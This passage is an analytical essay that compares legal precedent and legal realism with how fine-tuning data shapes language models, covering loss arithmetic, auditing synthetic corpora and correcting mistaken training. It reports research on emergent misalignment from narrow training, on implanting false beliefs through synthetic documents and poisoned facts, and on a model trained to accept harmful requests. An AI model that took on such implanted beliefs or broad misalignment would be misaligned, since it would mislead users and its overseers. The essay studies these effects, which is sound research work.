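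The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between *theoretical* and *practical* authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which it was made, such as who the judges were or how much time they had, give good grounds for believing it correct. It has practical authority if it partly makes the law what it is. Some legal systems officially grant precedents only theoretical authority. The common law grants them practical authority, even when they got the earlier law wrong. It could instead have made decisions binding only where the law had left more than one answer open, as the warning rule leaves open what counts as "serious".

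How strongly a decision binds depends on the rank of the courts. Under *stare decisis*, the doctrine of standing by earlier decisions, a federal trial judge in the United States must follow the rulings of the court of appeals for her circuit. An appeal court usually has to follow its own past decisions too, but it can *overrule* one, so that it no longer binds. It normally needs a better reason than disagreement, such as that the decision was plainly wrong. A higher court doesn't have to follow a lower one. Ranks and powers vary between countries and over time. Before 1966, according to Schauer, English practice left it to Parliament to undo a precedent, even one that the same court had set.

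A judge who dislikes a precedent can follow it anyway, distinguish it if the facts differ in a way that matters, or overrule it if her court has the power. Overruling is normally retroactive, so courts treat the old decision as never having stated the law correctly.

### One example against 900

Training has no ranks. Averaged over a corpus of N examples, each with a situation xᵢ and a response yᵢ, the loss that fine-tuning lowers is

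L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

The training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the model's loss on them, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower that loss, and goes on to the next batch. When a user asks about raw oysters, the model computes its answer from the parameters and the user's message. It doesn't look up the training example about cookie dough, whereas a judge who relies on a precedent can open the law report and read it.

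An idealised case shows how little one example counts for. Suppose the same question about dough appears 901 times in the corpus. In 900 examples the response is A, which has no warning, and in one it is B, which has a warning. Let the model be free to give any probability q to B and the rest to A. Its average loss on these examples is

L(q) = −[900 log(1 − q) + log q] / 901

The training loss is lowest when 900 / (1 − q) = 1 / q, so q = 1/901. The best-fitting model reproduces the frequencies in the data and includes the warning about once in 900 answers. If the developer adds copies of B until there are n, B's probability becomes n / (n + 900).

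| Copies of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 900 | 50% |
| 8,100 | 90% |
| 89,100 | 99% |

Alternatively, the developer could remove the 900 examples of A, after which a single B would be enough. (If the finished model always gave its most probable response, 901 copies of B would also do, but developers often let models sample among several responses.)

One supreme court decision would displace all 900 lower-court decisions, and issuing it 89,099 more times would not make it more binding. The civil-law doctrine of *jurisprudence constante* is closer to training, since it gives weight to repetition, but even there a long series of decisions has authority because courts decided the cases.

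### Where counting examples misleads

The calculation assumes that frequency alone decides between A and B, and that training on one situation leaves the others untouched. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the first assumption on small models trained from scratch. Each of 5,000 maths problems appeared in the main corpora with one correct solution and one wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every error the corpus generator could have made:

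share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters somewhat favored the truth, scoring 59%, but smaller models did not. When the wrong solutions all followed a consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Models did somewhat favor the truth over one false rule of a different design, but he hasn't established why.

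For a corpus, this suggests that training may partly filter out a generator's scattered slips but not a misreading it repeats every time, such as treating "serious" as "likely" in 900 examples. The result may not carry over, though, because a model can learn arithmetic well enough to recognize a wrong sum, but it can't calculate what a rule's drafters meant by a word.

The second assumption fails more dramatically. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. Betley and colleagues took a safety-trained model and trained it further on insecure code. The model then sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues have also reported what they call *weird generalization*, where other narrow habits in the training data become broader ones.

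*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Answers about boredom can change even if none of the advice mentions boredom, because all the answers depend on the same parameters. A run of bad tax decisions might lead judges to decide more tax cases badly, but we wouldn't expect it to make them worse at custody disputes.

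Zhang and colleagues found that even respectable data can make a model's behavior broadly worse. They trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted in another. Both datasets had this effect, though the downvoted answers did more damage. Some test questions were affected much more than others.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, show that the spread follows a pattern. They trained five models on unsafe answers about either medicine or extreme sports, varying the amount of data and many other settings. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe answers in the subject it had trained on and in others, such as cooking and home repairs. Writing p for the rate in the training subject and p′ for the rate in another subject, they found

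Φ⁻¹(p′) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. For each pair of subjects, most models fell close to one line. The line was less reliable for predicting a model that the researchers had left out of the fit. Unsafe behavior also spread from sports to medicine much less in one model than in the others.

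Standard ways to limit overfitting mostly moved models along the same line, so they reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and changing which layers were trained had more effect. Training only the last three gave a shallower line than training only the first three, with a slope of 0.37 instead of 0.63 from medicine to home repairs. If both lines had α = −1, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 90% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 30% of the time with the shallower slope and 42% with the steeper one. The method didn't help with excessive flattery, which spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

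The instructions that accompany training examples also affect how widely a habit spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case at OpenAI in which training rewarded a model for metaphors about creatures while it played a nerdy character, and a chatbot began mentioning goblins in conversations where they were irrelevant. The researchers recreated this by training models to mention goblins under a fixed instruction. A model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned them under many other instructions, while for some characters the habit stayed confined to the character it was trained on.

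Across 120 trained models and four behaviors, habits tended to spread further when the training instruction put the model in an internal state close to its default. The correlation between distance from the default and narrowness of spread was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. In law, rules of jurisdiction settle in advance how far a decision reaches, so a lawyer in Ohio can look up whether a Texas decision binds her court. A developer has to measure how far an example reaches, but can also influence it. Zhao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for drifting from its original behavior under other instructions could confine a habit to the context where the model learned it.

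Frequency therefore remains a fair guide to how a model will answer a question that its corpus covers many times, but it is little help in predicting how those examples will affect answers to other questions. A developer who adds 89,100 copies of the dough warning to fix one answer may change many others.

### Learning which sources to trust

The loss formula treats an example from a trusted source like any other. But if text from one source has helped predict other text, a model might learn to make more use of that source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with invented names for famous people.

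In the first stage of training, the model read definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings that identified its source. One source's definitions always matched the answers, and the other's never did. In the second stage, the model read new definitions from both sources without any questions. It later answered questions about the new names better when the definition had come from the reliable source.

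The result is striking because both sources' new definitions were equally accurate, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned about the strings. The difference was small but statistically significant, and was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. The effect disappeared under certain word orders, and in one test the model did better with definitions from a new source than with those from the reliable one.

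A developer might hope to create something like a supreme court by marking a few training examples as authoritative and teaching the model to give them extra weight. The model would learn to do so only if the mark helped it predict other text. The marked examples would therefore have a kind of theoretical authority, where a source deserves attention because it has usually been right. A trial judge must follow her court of appeals even if she thinks it has been wrong for years, because practical authority doesn't depend on a track record in this way.

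Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary signs of credibility matter much in training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on about 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody recognizable. The choice of source made no real difference to how fully the models adopted the claim. Consistency between documents and direct statement of the claim mattered much more.

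The variety of the documents also mattered, so their number was again only one factor. With the total fixed at 40,000, documents written from many different prompts did little better than paraphrases of one text when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly. But they did much better at getting the model to use the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for an oven. So a developer who wants a new reading of "serious" to apply to oysters and lightning should probably vary the examples instead of copying one.

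Models respond more readily to sources that are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models choosing between conflicting claims in a prompt clearly preferred the more credible source. But it also proposes extra training to stop models from being swayed by repetition, which suggests that even in a prompt, repeating a claim can make models more likely to favor it.

Exclusionary reasons seem harder still. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models one reliable and one unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. When Reuters was the reliable source, the unreliable one still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better. People also find it hard to disregard something they have just read, so comparing models with judges would require testing judges too. But the result shows that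 a model told to exclude a consideration may still be influenced by it.

### How tightly precedent binds judges

A legal realist could object that the comparison so far is unfair, because it sets how judges should treat precedent against how training actually works. Realists held that precedent is one influence on a judge among many, and often a weak one. As Schauer describes their view, a judge usually prefers one outcome before consulting the precedents, and then searches a huge stock of earlier cases for something that justifies it. If so, a precedent pushes slightly toward one outcome, much as a training example does.

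Schauer says most empirical studies of the US Supreme Court find that its own precedents rarely explain its decisions, although its opinions constantly cite them. He mentions exceptions, such as Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in *Griswold* but later accepted it as a precedent and voted with the majority in *Roe*.

Edmundson (2007), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, thinks Schauer exaggerates the weakness of precedent. Both writers test for the force of precedent by asking whether a judge needs a better reason to disregard a precedent than her belief that it was wrong, and both agree that a court can overrule some precedents and still pass. But Edmundson points out that precedent can play a part in a decision without changing the outcome. If a justice thinks a ruling is good policy and also that precedent requires it, nobody can tell from her vote whether one reason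 moved her or both did.

He also notes that justices sometimes have no view of their own, especially on technical questions, and can then follow a precedent instead of having to form one. Studies that look for justices voting against their preferences will miss these cases. He adds that a weak rule is still a rule, and gives the example of baseball's infield fly rule, which is part of the game even though umpires rarely invoke it and many fans don't understand it.

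The Supreme Court is also an unusual place to test the power of precedent. No court sits above it, it can overrule itself, and it mostly hears questions that have divided other judges. The appeals judge who thought his own decision was hostile to the Constitution had much less freedom. So the realists have a good case about the Supreme Court, where precedent may be only one of several causes of a decision, but that doesn't show that precedent is equally weak in lower courts.

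Even when a precedent has little influence on a judge's decision, she can cite it, distinguish it or say that it was wrong, and the losing lawyer can look it up and argue that she misread it. The citation may not explain her decision, as many realists suspected, but her critics can still check it. A trained model can't use its training examples this way. When it leaves a warning out of an answer about oysters, the answer contains no reference to the examples that shaped it. If a user asks why the warning is missing, the model can write a plausible reason, but it has no list of those examples to consult.

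The difference between binding authority and statistical influence shows when someone discredits the source. A judge who learned that a reported decision was forged would stop treating it as law, whatever she thought of its reasoning. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test on models that had learned false claims from synthetic documents. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this only slightly reduced how often the models' answers agreed with the false claims. When asked to criticize a text that contained some of the most absurd claims, the models did identify some of them as false, but apparently because those claims clashed with other things they had learned.

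By contrast, the same instruction made models abandon a false claim much more often when the claim appeared only in the prompt. There, the claim was a separate statement that the model could set aside, but after training it no longer existed as a separate text.

### A ruling the model can read

A developer can restore a source by showing the model the specification when it answers, as in the systems that Kolt and colleagues mention. The developer could also add a short ruling to the prompt, such as "A small chance of grave illness counts as serious", which the model could then apply to oysters and quote in its answer. The ruling might outweigh the 900 mistaken examples without new training.

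A written rule might not completely outweigh habits from training. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of those in their test. When they added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, it still accepted 26.2%, compared with none for the original model. When they instructed the original model to accept harmful requests, it accepted only 76.1%, presumably because its earlier safety training still had some influence. In both cases the written rule competed with habits from training, much as the realists thought written law competes with a judge's other motives.

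A source in the prompt also does not always show in the answer. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to rely on statements in their prompts. On facts from other datasets, these models accepted between 74% and 100% without citing the prompt. A user who saw only the answer might not realize that it relied on a statement in the prompt. But the developer can record the prompt and check it later, which is easier than reconstructing the effect of a training corpus.

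Researchers could adapt Schauer's test for precedent to find out whether a model treats such a ruling as an authority. They would write rulings that the model would normally reject, and attribute each one sometimes to the developer and sometimes to an anonymous user. If the model followed the rulings only when they were attributed to the developer, the source would be making the difference. Edmundson's point would still apply, since the test would show nothing about rulings the model would have followed anyway. It also couldn't show whether the model follows a ruling because of its source, in Hart's sense, or only has a habit of complying with text that carries a certain label.

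### What takes the place of overruling

Prompts have limited space, and a developer may want the model to interpret "serious" correctly without a reminder. The developer then has to change the corpus or the model. The simplest option is to delete the 900 mistaken examples, but the developer has to find them first, and a search for "dough" won't turn up examples about oysters or lightning that rest on the same misreading. Deleting the examples also doesn't change a model that has already trained on them.

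Instead of deleting examples, the developer could *reweight* them, which means making some count for more than others in the average loss. If example i has weight wᵢ, training lowers

L(θ) = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

In the idealised case, giving the single B a weight of 89,100 has the same effect as copying it that many times. Giving each of the 900 mistaken examples a weight of 1/89,100 works equally well. The developer sets these weights and the model cannot see them, so they do not give an example the rank of a supreme court decision. Extreme weights are also risky, because a model that trains so heavily on one text may learn its wording instead of its reading of the rule, and the side effects on other subjects are hard to foresee. A few thousand varied examples of the correct reading would probably be safer than one with an enormous weight.

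The developer could add such examples and continue training the same model. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how well this works for false facts. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then tried two remedies on a Qwen model. One was further training on text that left out the affected countries. The false answers didn't fade, and in one experiment they rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

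The other remedy was to train the model on the true capitals. The model then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. The researchers also tested it with a game in which it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The corrected model's answers led to the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A model that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

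This failure occurred when the false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training. When they had appeared alongside the true ones, the model scored 82.7% after correction and did no worse overall than models without the false training. The severe result comes from only three runs of one kind of model, so it may be unusual. Developers still have reason to check more than whether a model can state a rule, because after corrective training it might define "serious" correctly when asked and still leave out the warning about oysters.

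A quick recovery can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models made broadly misaligned through narrow training seemed to be cured almost at once by a few well-behaved examples. The paper traces most of this cure to differences in response length. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could be pushed back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior several times. A developer who sees a problem vanish after a little training should therefore check whether the new examples differ superficially from the old ones.

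The most dependable correction is to take a copy of the model saved before it trained on the mistaken examples and train it on a repaired corpus. The developer must have kept that copy and must repeat all the later training. If the generator that wrote the corpus and the model under repair share an ancestor that treated "serious" as meaning "likely", returning to the saved copy won't remove that error. And unlike a court that overrules a decision, the developer can't make the correction retroactive, because people will already have acted on the old model's answers.

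## Which legal-realist claims still hold

A developer can't detect a generator's misreading of "serious" from the specification alone, because the word looks the same however the generator reads it. The legal realists thought that lawyers who studied only statutes and doctrine had a similar problem. Six of their claims concern how decisions relate to rules, and a developer could test each of them on a synthetic alignment corpus.

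One can accept some of these claims and reject others, as the realists themselves did. Leiter (1997), in *Rethinking Legal Realism*, complains that most summaries of the movement describe only Jerome Frank's views, and portray judges as doing what they like and then picking a rule to justify it. Frank was extreme even among realists, and knew it. Leiter thinks the realists shared a narrower claim, that judges respond primarily to the facts of a case.

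### Read the decisions as well as the rules

In his 1930 article "A Realistic Jurisprudence—The Next Step," Llewellyn urged lawyers to check paper rules against what courts regularly do. This advice is useful because both people and data generators may apply a rule in ways that a reader of the rule would not expect.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a corpus applies the rule "warn the user only when the risk is serious". She draws 400 low-risk examples at random. To keep the ambiguity of "serious" out of the count, she uses only situations in which harm is both unlikely and mild, such as peeling carrots or stapling a booklet. Whether "serious" means likely or grave, none of these responses should contain a warning. She finds one in 260 of them, or 65%. For a share p of n examples, the usual 95% interval is

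p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This comes to 65% plus or minus 4.7 points, or about 60 to 70%. The generator clearly isn't following the rule as written.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. A second reader might judge that 40 of the 400 situations were risky after all. If all 40 had warnings, excluding them would lower the count to 220 out of 360, or 61%. But the auditor can sample easy cases as well as hard ones, which a lawyer relying on law reports cannot do.

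The audit shows that the corpus departs from the paper rule, but it doesn't show what rule the generator follows instead. Suppose the 400 examples look like this:

| Situation | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner using a tool | 245 | 5 |
| An experienced user without a tool | 15 | 135 |

The rule "warn beginners" matches 380 of the 400 examples, and so does "warn anyone who is using a tool". The two rules give different results for a beginner without a tool or an expert with one, but the sample contains neither. Holmes thought lawyers could reconstruct the whole body of the law from one generation's reports if everything earlier were burned. They could certainly construct a body of law that fitted the reports, but it might differ from the original wherever no reported case distinguished between two rules.

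In 2024, Findeis and colleagues proposed *inverse constitutional AI*, a way to automate this kind of reconstruction. Their method starts with pairs of responses and a record of which one someone preferred in each pair. A model suggests principles that might explain the choices. The method then groups similar principles and keeps those that best help a model reproduce the choices. Henneking and Beger later refined how the method generates and groups principles.

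A corpus normally contains one response per situation, so the developer would first need pairs of responses to the same situation. The pipeline may already have produced some, such as a draft and its rewrite. The developer would still have the auditor's problem with the recovered principles. If "warn beginners" and "warn tool users" reproduce the same 95% of choices, the developer can't use the score to choose between them.

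Llewellyn's advice holds for a corpus, and a developer should apply it to both the corpus and the trained model. The model's behavior is separate from the corpus, so its answers need their own audit.

### Rules that leave the outcome open

Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision*, printed a selection of the canons that courts use to interpret statutes in two columns, headed "Thrust" and "Parry". Under "Thrust", a statute cannot go beyond its text, while under "Parry", a court may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. Another canon bars courts from interpreting a statute where the legislature has stated its design distinctly, and its opposite lets them look for the real purpose behind the stated one.

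Llewellyn thought both columns of canons were correct, and he took the same view of precedent. He counted 26 ways of handling earlier cases in one day's opinions from a good state court, and considered all of them legitimate. A disputed question of law might therefore have two, three or ten correct answers, and the court had to choose among them. Citing a canon couldn't justify the choice, so a lawyer had to persuade the court that her reading made good sense in the situation.

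The warning rule is open in the same way. A generator that keeps to the text still has to choose between two ordinary meanings of "serious". One that looks for a purpose has to decide whether the rule is meant to spare users needless warnings, which favors leaving the warning out of the cookie dough example, or to prevent grave harm, which favors keeping it. These choices arise even outside a courtroom, because the wording is general and there is more than one respectable way to read it.

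Leiter says most realists made their claim mainly about litigated cases, especially those that reach an appeal. He is responding to the common objection that they generalized from hard cases, since easy disputes rarely reach an appeal. He says most realists knew this, and that some members of the later critical legal studies movement stretched the claim to all law.

Llewellyn thought that about six in ten cases were very easy to decide, even on appeal. Benjamin Cardozo had put the share at 90%, according to *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules* (2022). Cardozo thought legal rules settled these cases in advance, while Llewellyn thought the court had such a clear sense of what the situation called for that the legal authorities seemed to support it. An easy training example can hide the same difference. The bleach example includes a warning whether the generator applied the rule or would have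 warned the user anyway.

Scholars still disagree about how much indeterminacy the realists showed. Dagan (2024), in *The Real Legacy of American Legal Realism*, argues that Leiter understates their attack on the idea that official sources such as statutes and precedents settle cases. Etchemendy, in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, thinks the attack proved less than most lawyers believe. The realists showed that lawyers could build equally good arguments for opposite conclusions. In his view, this shows only that lawyers with ordinary abilities, training and resources can't know the answers to many legal questions, and it leaves open whether each question has a right answer. He adds that the realists' practical program did not require a stronger conclusion.

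Etchemendy's distinction also makes little practical difference in the dough case. Whether or not the people who wrote the warning rule ever agreed on a meaning, the generator can't find one in the text, so the developer has the same reason to ask them.

The developer could measure how open a rule is by having the generator answer 1,000 situations twice, once told to read the rule by its text and once by its purpose. Suppose switching the instruction changes 1% of outcomes in 900 easy situations and 40% in 100 borderline ones. That is 49 changes, or 4.9% of all outcomes. Someone who studied only the borderline situations would estimate 40%, about eight times the overall rate.

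A corpus can also err in the opposite direction, by making a rule look clearer than it is. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024) proposes having models write cases that give content to vague principles, and asking people which cases match their understanding. Caputo worries that a model may mostly write cases near a word's most likely meaning. The corpus would then contain many clear cases, such as bleach, and very few borderline ones, such as dough.

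A rule can be unclear even if outcomes rarely change. Llewellyn pointed out that a court's traditions or temper can put a technically available reading psychologically out of reach. Similarly, a generator may give the same answer almost every time to a question that the rule leaves open. The claim that rules leave outcomes open therefore holds for borderline examples, but it doesn't imply that the generator is unpredictable.

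### Facts against doctrine

In 1928 Herman Oliphant, another realist, compared decisions about promises not to compete. Courts found ways to enforce these promises when the seller of a business had made them to the buyer, and to invalidate them when an employee had promised not to compete with an employer after leaving. The decisions would have seemed contradictory to a lawyer looking for one general rule, but sorting them by situation revealed a pattern.

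A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2006) cites Oliphant's work as a model of realist method. It describes several realists who read lines of cases closely, compared the official explanation of each decision with its facts, and looked for the unspoken norms that better explained the results.

All decisions respond to facts in some sense, since a rule has to apply to something. The claim that decisions respond to facts becomes interesting when a fact that is irrelevant under the official rule changes the outcome. Holmes gives an example of a fact that shouldn't change it. A lawyer doesn't mention that her client wore a white hat when he made a contract, because she expects the court to act the same way whatever he wore on his head.

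Oliphant had to work with the cases that courts happened to decide, which differed from each other in many ways at once. A developer can give a generator the same situation again with one fact changed, and the generator won't remember its first answer. This would settle what the audit left open about beginners and tools. Suppose the developer takes 100 low-risk situations and writes four versions of each:

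| User | Warnings with a tool | Warnings without a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98 | 93 |
| Experienced | 14 | 10 |

Changing the user's experience changes the number of warnings by more than 80, while adding or removing the tool changes it by 4 or 5. "Warn beginners" is therefore the better description. The developer should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the hat. If that alters many responses, either the generator is sensitive to such details or its answers vary between runs.

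Rerunning the same prompts unchanged distinguishes these explanations. If a generator warned at random in 65% of responses, regardless of the facts, two runs would differ on about 46% of the situations, since 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455. Changing a fact has to produce more disagreement than that to show that the fact affected the warnings.

To compare the effect of facts with that of doctrine, the developer then changes the rule and keeps the facts the same. Suppose the new rule is "warn the user about every risk, however small", and warnings to experienced users without tools rise from 10 to 25. Reversing the rule added 15 warnings, whereas making the user a beginner added 83. This generator would fit Oliphant's claim that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to the stated doctrine. Another generator might respond much more to the rule, so the developer can't assume the result in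 advance.

These tests assume that the developer can change one fact without changing others. A user who has peeled carrots for twenty years is probably an adult, so changing the user from beginner to expert may also change the age the generator infers. Stating the user's age in every version would help.

Responding strongly to facts isn't always a fault. Llewellyn thought courts made better rules when they attended to the type of situation in front of them. He was more wary of sympathy for particular litigants, who may be unusual. Beginners are a type of user, and the developer might decide they should get more warnings. If so, the specification should contain a rule about beginners, so that people can discuss it.

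Realists disagreed about how far to take the claim. Llewellyn wrote that Oliphant and others seemed at times to think that orthodox rules had almost no influence on how judges reacted to the facts. He said he couldn't understand this position, and he thought that some paper rules did guide courts.

A related dispute concerns *working rules*, the unwritten rules that officials may follow in practice. Schauer has argued that these rules make many cases easy even where the rules in the books don't. The law would then be fairly predictable, though not from the books alone. *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules* objects that this view fits badly with another realist idea, that factors outside the law drive decisions. We can predict the result if a judge follows an unwritten rule that sellers must keep their promises, but we may not be able to if she considers fairness, policy and the parties afresh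 each time.

A developer can test a recovered rule on new examples to tell whether a generator is better described as following a rule or as responding to many influences. If 65% of examples contain warnings, always guessing "warning" is right 65% of the time. If the rule "warn beginners" is right 95% of the time, the generator behaves as though it had a working rule. If the best rule anyone can find is right only 70% of the time, many influences probably shape the output.

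Even a score of 95% wouldn't prove that the generator uses such a rule. Llewellyn noted in 1960 that "rule of decision" can mean either a regular practice of deciding one way or a rule for deciding, and that one can exist without the other. The score is evidence only of a practice. That may be enough for a developer who wants to repair the corpus, but not for one who wants to know how the generator will handle a new kind of situation.

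### Reasons that come after the result

In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), the federal trial judge Joseph Hutcheson admitted that he decided difficult cases by waiting for a hunch. As a young lawyer, he had heard a respected judge announce that he would do this, and thought it a poor joke. After eleven years on the bench, he did the same. He studied the evidence and the arguments, brooded over them, and waited for a flash of understanding. He called the written opinion an "apologia" for a decision he had already made.

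In one patent case, the parties disagreed about whether a device was an invention or merely a mechanical advance. Hutcheson told the lawyers that he would wait for his hunch. When it came, he decided that the device was an invention and wrote an opinion full of legal terms to support that decision. The dispute ended because the lawyer who believed in hunches was satisfied with the result and the other lawyer was satisfied with the opinion.

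Hutcheson limited this account to difficult cases, and said he decided plain ones more or less by rule of thumb. He also thought that a lawyer wants only hunches that help her client win, while a judge follows his wherever they lead. Frank went further in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). According to a summary that Leiter quotes, Frank held that judges begin with the conclusion they want, then find facts and choose rules to justify it. Leiter rejects much of the popular picture of realism but accepts that rationalization was central to it.

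Jerome Frank's claim that judges start with a conclusion and then look for reasons fits some pipelines better than it fits any court. If a developer tells a generator to write an example in which the assistant gives no warning, the conclusion comes first. The generator then supplies the reasons and also invents the facts, so it can make the user an expert who is in no danger. Frank's judges could only choose among facts that someone had presented to them. The developer also knows that the conclusion came first, because the prompt specifies it, whereas outsiders could only suspect this of Judge Hutcheson until he admitted that he decided cases by hunch.

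When the prompt doesn't determine the answer, the developer can test whether the generator's stated reasons affect it. Suppose the generator writes its reasons before its answer in 100 borderline examples. The developer stops it after the reasons, replaces them with equally fluent reasons for the opposite answer, and lets it continue. If 90 of the answers stay the same, the stated reasons have little effect. If 90 change, the answers depend on the written reasons, though something else may have led the generator to write the original ones.

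Up to this point, the realist lesson carries over. Nobody should treat the reasons in a corpus as a reliable account of why its examples came out as they did. Some realists also inferred that opinions matter less than results, and for training that inference is wrong. Let x be the situation, r the reason and a the answer. If the reason comes first in an example, training lowers

−log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)

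If the answer comes first, training lowers

−log p(a | x) − log p(r | x, a)

When a training example gives the reason before the answer, training makes the answer more probable given that reason. If someone later asks about raw oysters, the trained model can write that a small chance of grave illness counts as serious, and that sentence then influences the rest of the response. A reason placed after the answer comes too late to influence that answer, but training on it still changes the parameters that produce every later answer, so it may also affect what the model says about oysters.

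Neither formula contains a term for sincerity, so a reason the generator made up after choosing an answer has the same effect on training as an identical reason that led to the answer. The midtraining experiment with cheese preferences supports this, since neither explanation had to be the real cause of the preferences to shape what a model learned.

Opinions also have some of this effect in law. Later lawyers could read Hutcheson's opinion in the patent case but not the hunch behind it. Llewellyn observed in 1930 that lawyers thought a decision unlikely to win acceptance without a good justification in terms of the paper rules, however appealing it was on the facts. A judge who can't write that justification may have to give up the hunch. The closest counterpart in a data pipeline is a filter that discards badly reasoned examples.

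A developer should therefore doubt that a generated reason explains the generator's output, and should check the reason carefully before training on it. If the generator correctly warns against eating raw dough but claims that all raw food is dangerous, the filter shouldn't pass the example just because the warning is right. The trained model may learn the bad reason too, and start warning people about safe raw foods such as apples.

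### The character of the judge

Frank attributed decisions mainly to "uniquely individual factors" from a judge's whole life history. Many people associate this claim with realism, though Leiter considers it untypical. On his reading, most realists were interested in patterns that judges shared, which would be hard to find if each judge followed personal taste.

Llewellyn thought that a judge's temperament and the style of the period both affect how judges treat precedent. He described one kind of judge who enjoys creating things, accepts risk and treats law as a tool for the general welfare. Another kind loves order, has seen a lot of careless innovation and prefers to leave reform to the legislature. Most judges fall somewhere between them, and the mix on a particular bench affects how freely it treats precedent. Each period also had its own style. American judges of 1820–1850 generally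 felt free to reshape the law in light of principle, while those of 1880–1910 felt a duty to keep it orderly.

Social scientists have tried to measure such influences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, the leading studies estimate how much law and other factors, such as political ideology, each contribute to decisions. In these studies, "law" mainly covers statutes and earlier holdings, and sometimes the accepted methods of interpreting them.

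Frank's version of legal realism depends on judges having had different lives. A generator has no childhood or career, but its training may leave it with stable habits, such as a tendency to warn beginners. To see those habits, the developer needs to compare its outputs with another generator's outputs for the same prompts.

Suppose the developer gives a second generator the 400 low-risk situations from the audit, and it warns in 180 of them. Its warning rate is 45%, compared with 65% for the first generator, and a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 13 to 27 points. Both generators must answer the same situations. If each invents its own, the second might warn less often only because it wrote about safer activities. Repeating the first generator's run is again a useful check.

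The developer can then do what the social scientists do with ideology, and compare the effect of the decider with the effect of the law. Suppose both generators also answer under the rule that demands a warning about every risk:

| Generator | Warn only about serious risks | Warn about every risk |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 71% |
| Second | 45% | 95% |

The first generator's warning rate hardly changes with the rule, so its habits explain most of its behavior. The second's rate rises by 50 points. The second still warns too often under the original rule, but a developer could probably improve it by rewriting the prompt, whereas the first might need replacing. Whether character or law matters more therefore depends on the generator.

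Part of what looks like a generator's character may come from the drafting prompt. If a friendlier prompt reduces the first generator's warning rate from 65% to 30%, its caution isn't as fixed as it seemed. The developer should try several wordings before attributing the caution to the model.

Swapping one current model for another is also unlikely to reveal a period style, such as the shared preference for broad readings that He and colleagues found. Comparing the text of two corpora will not reveal traits that pass through subliminal learning. To detect those traits, the developer would need to train a model on each corpus and compare the results.

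With those changes, the claim survives. A generator's habits can shape a corpus as a judge's character shapes her decisions.

### Law as prediction

Holmes asked his audience to look at the law as a bad man would. Such a man wants to know whether a court will make him pay or send him to prison, not whether a rule is just or how lawyers derive it. Holmes defined a legal duty as a prediction that a court would make someone suffer for doing or failing to do a certain thing, and the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

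H. L. A. Hart objected that the prediction theory of law makes nonsense of judging, because a judge who asks what the law is would be trying to predict her own decision. Leiter says this objection made realism a joke among English-speaking legal philosophers. He thinks it doesn't apply to the realists, because they were trying to explain decisions, not define the word "law".

Holmes may also have been less of a realist than his admirers thought. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, warns that later generations read their own ideas into Holmes's essay, and that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. Holmes said he was separating law from morals only to learn and understand the law.

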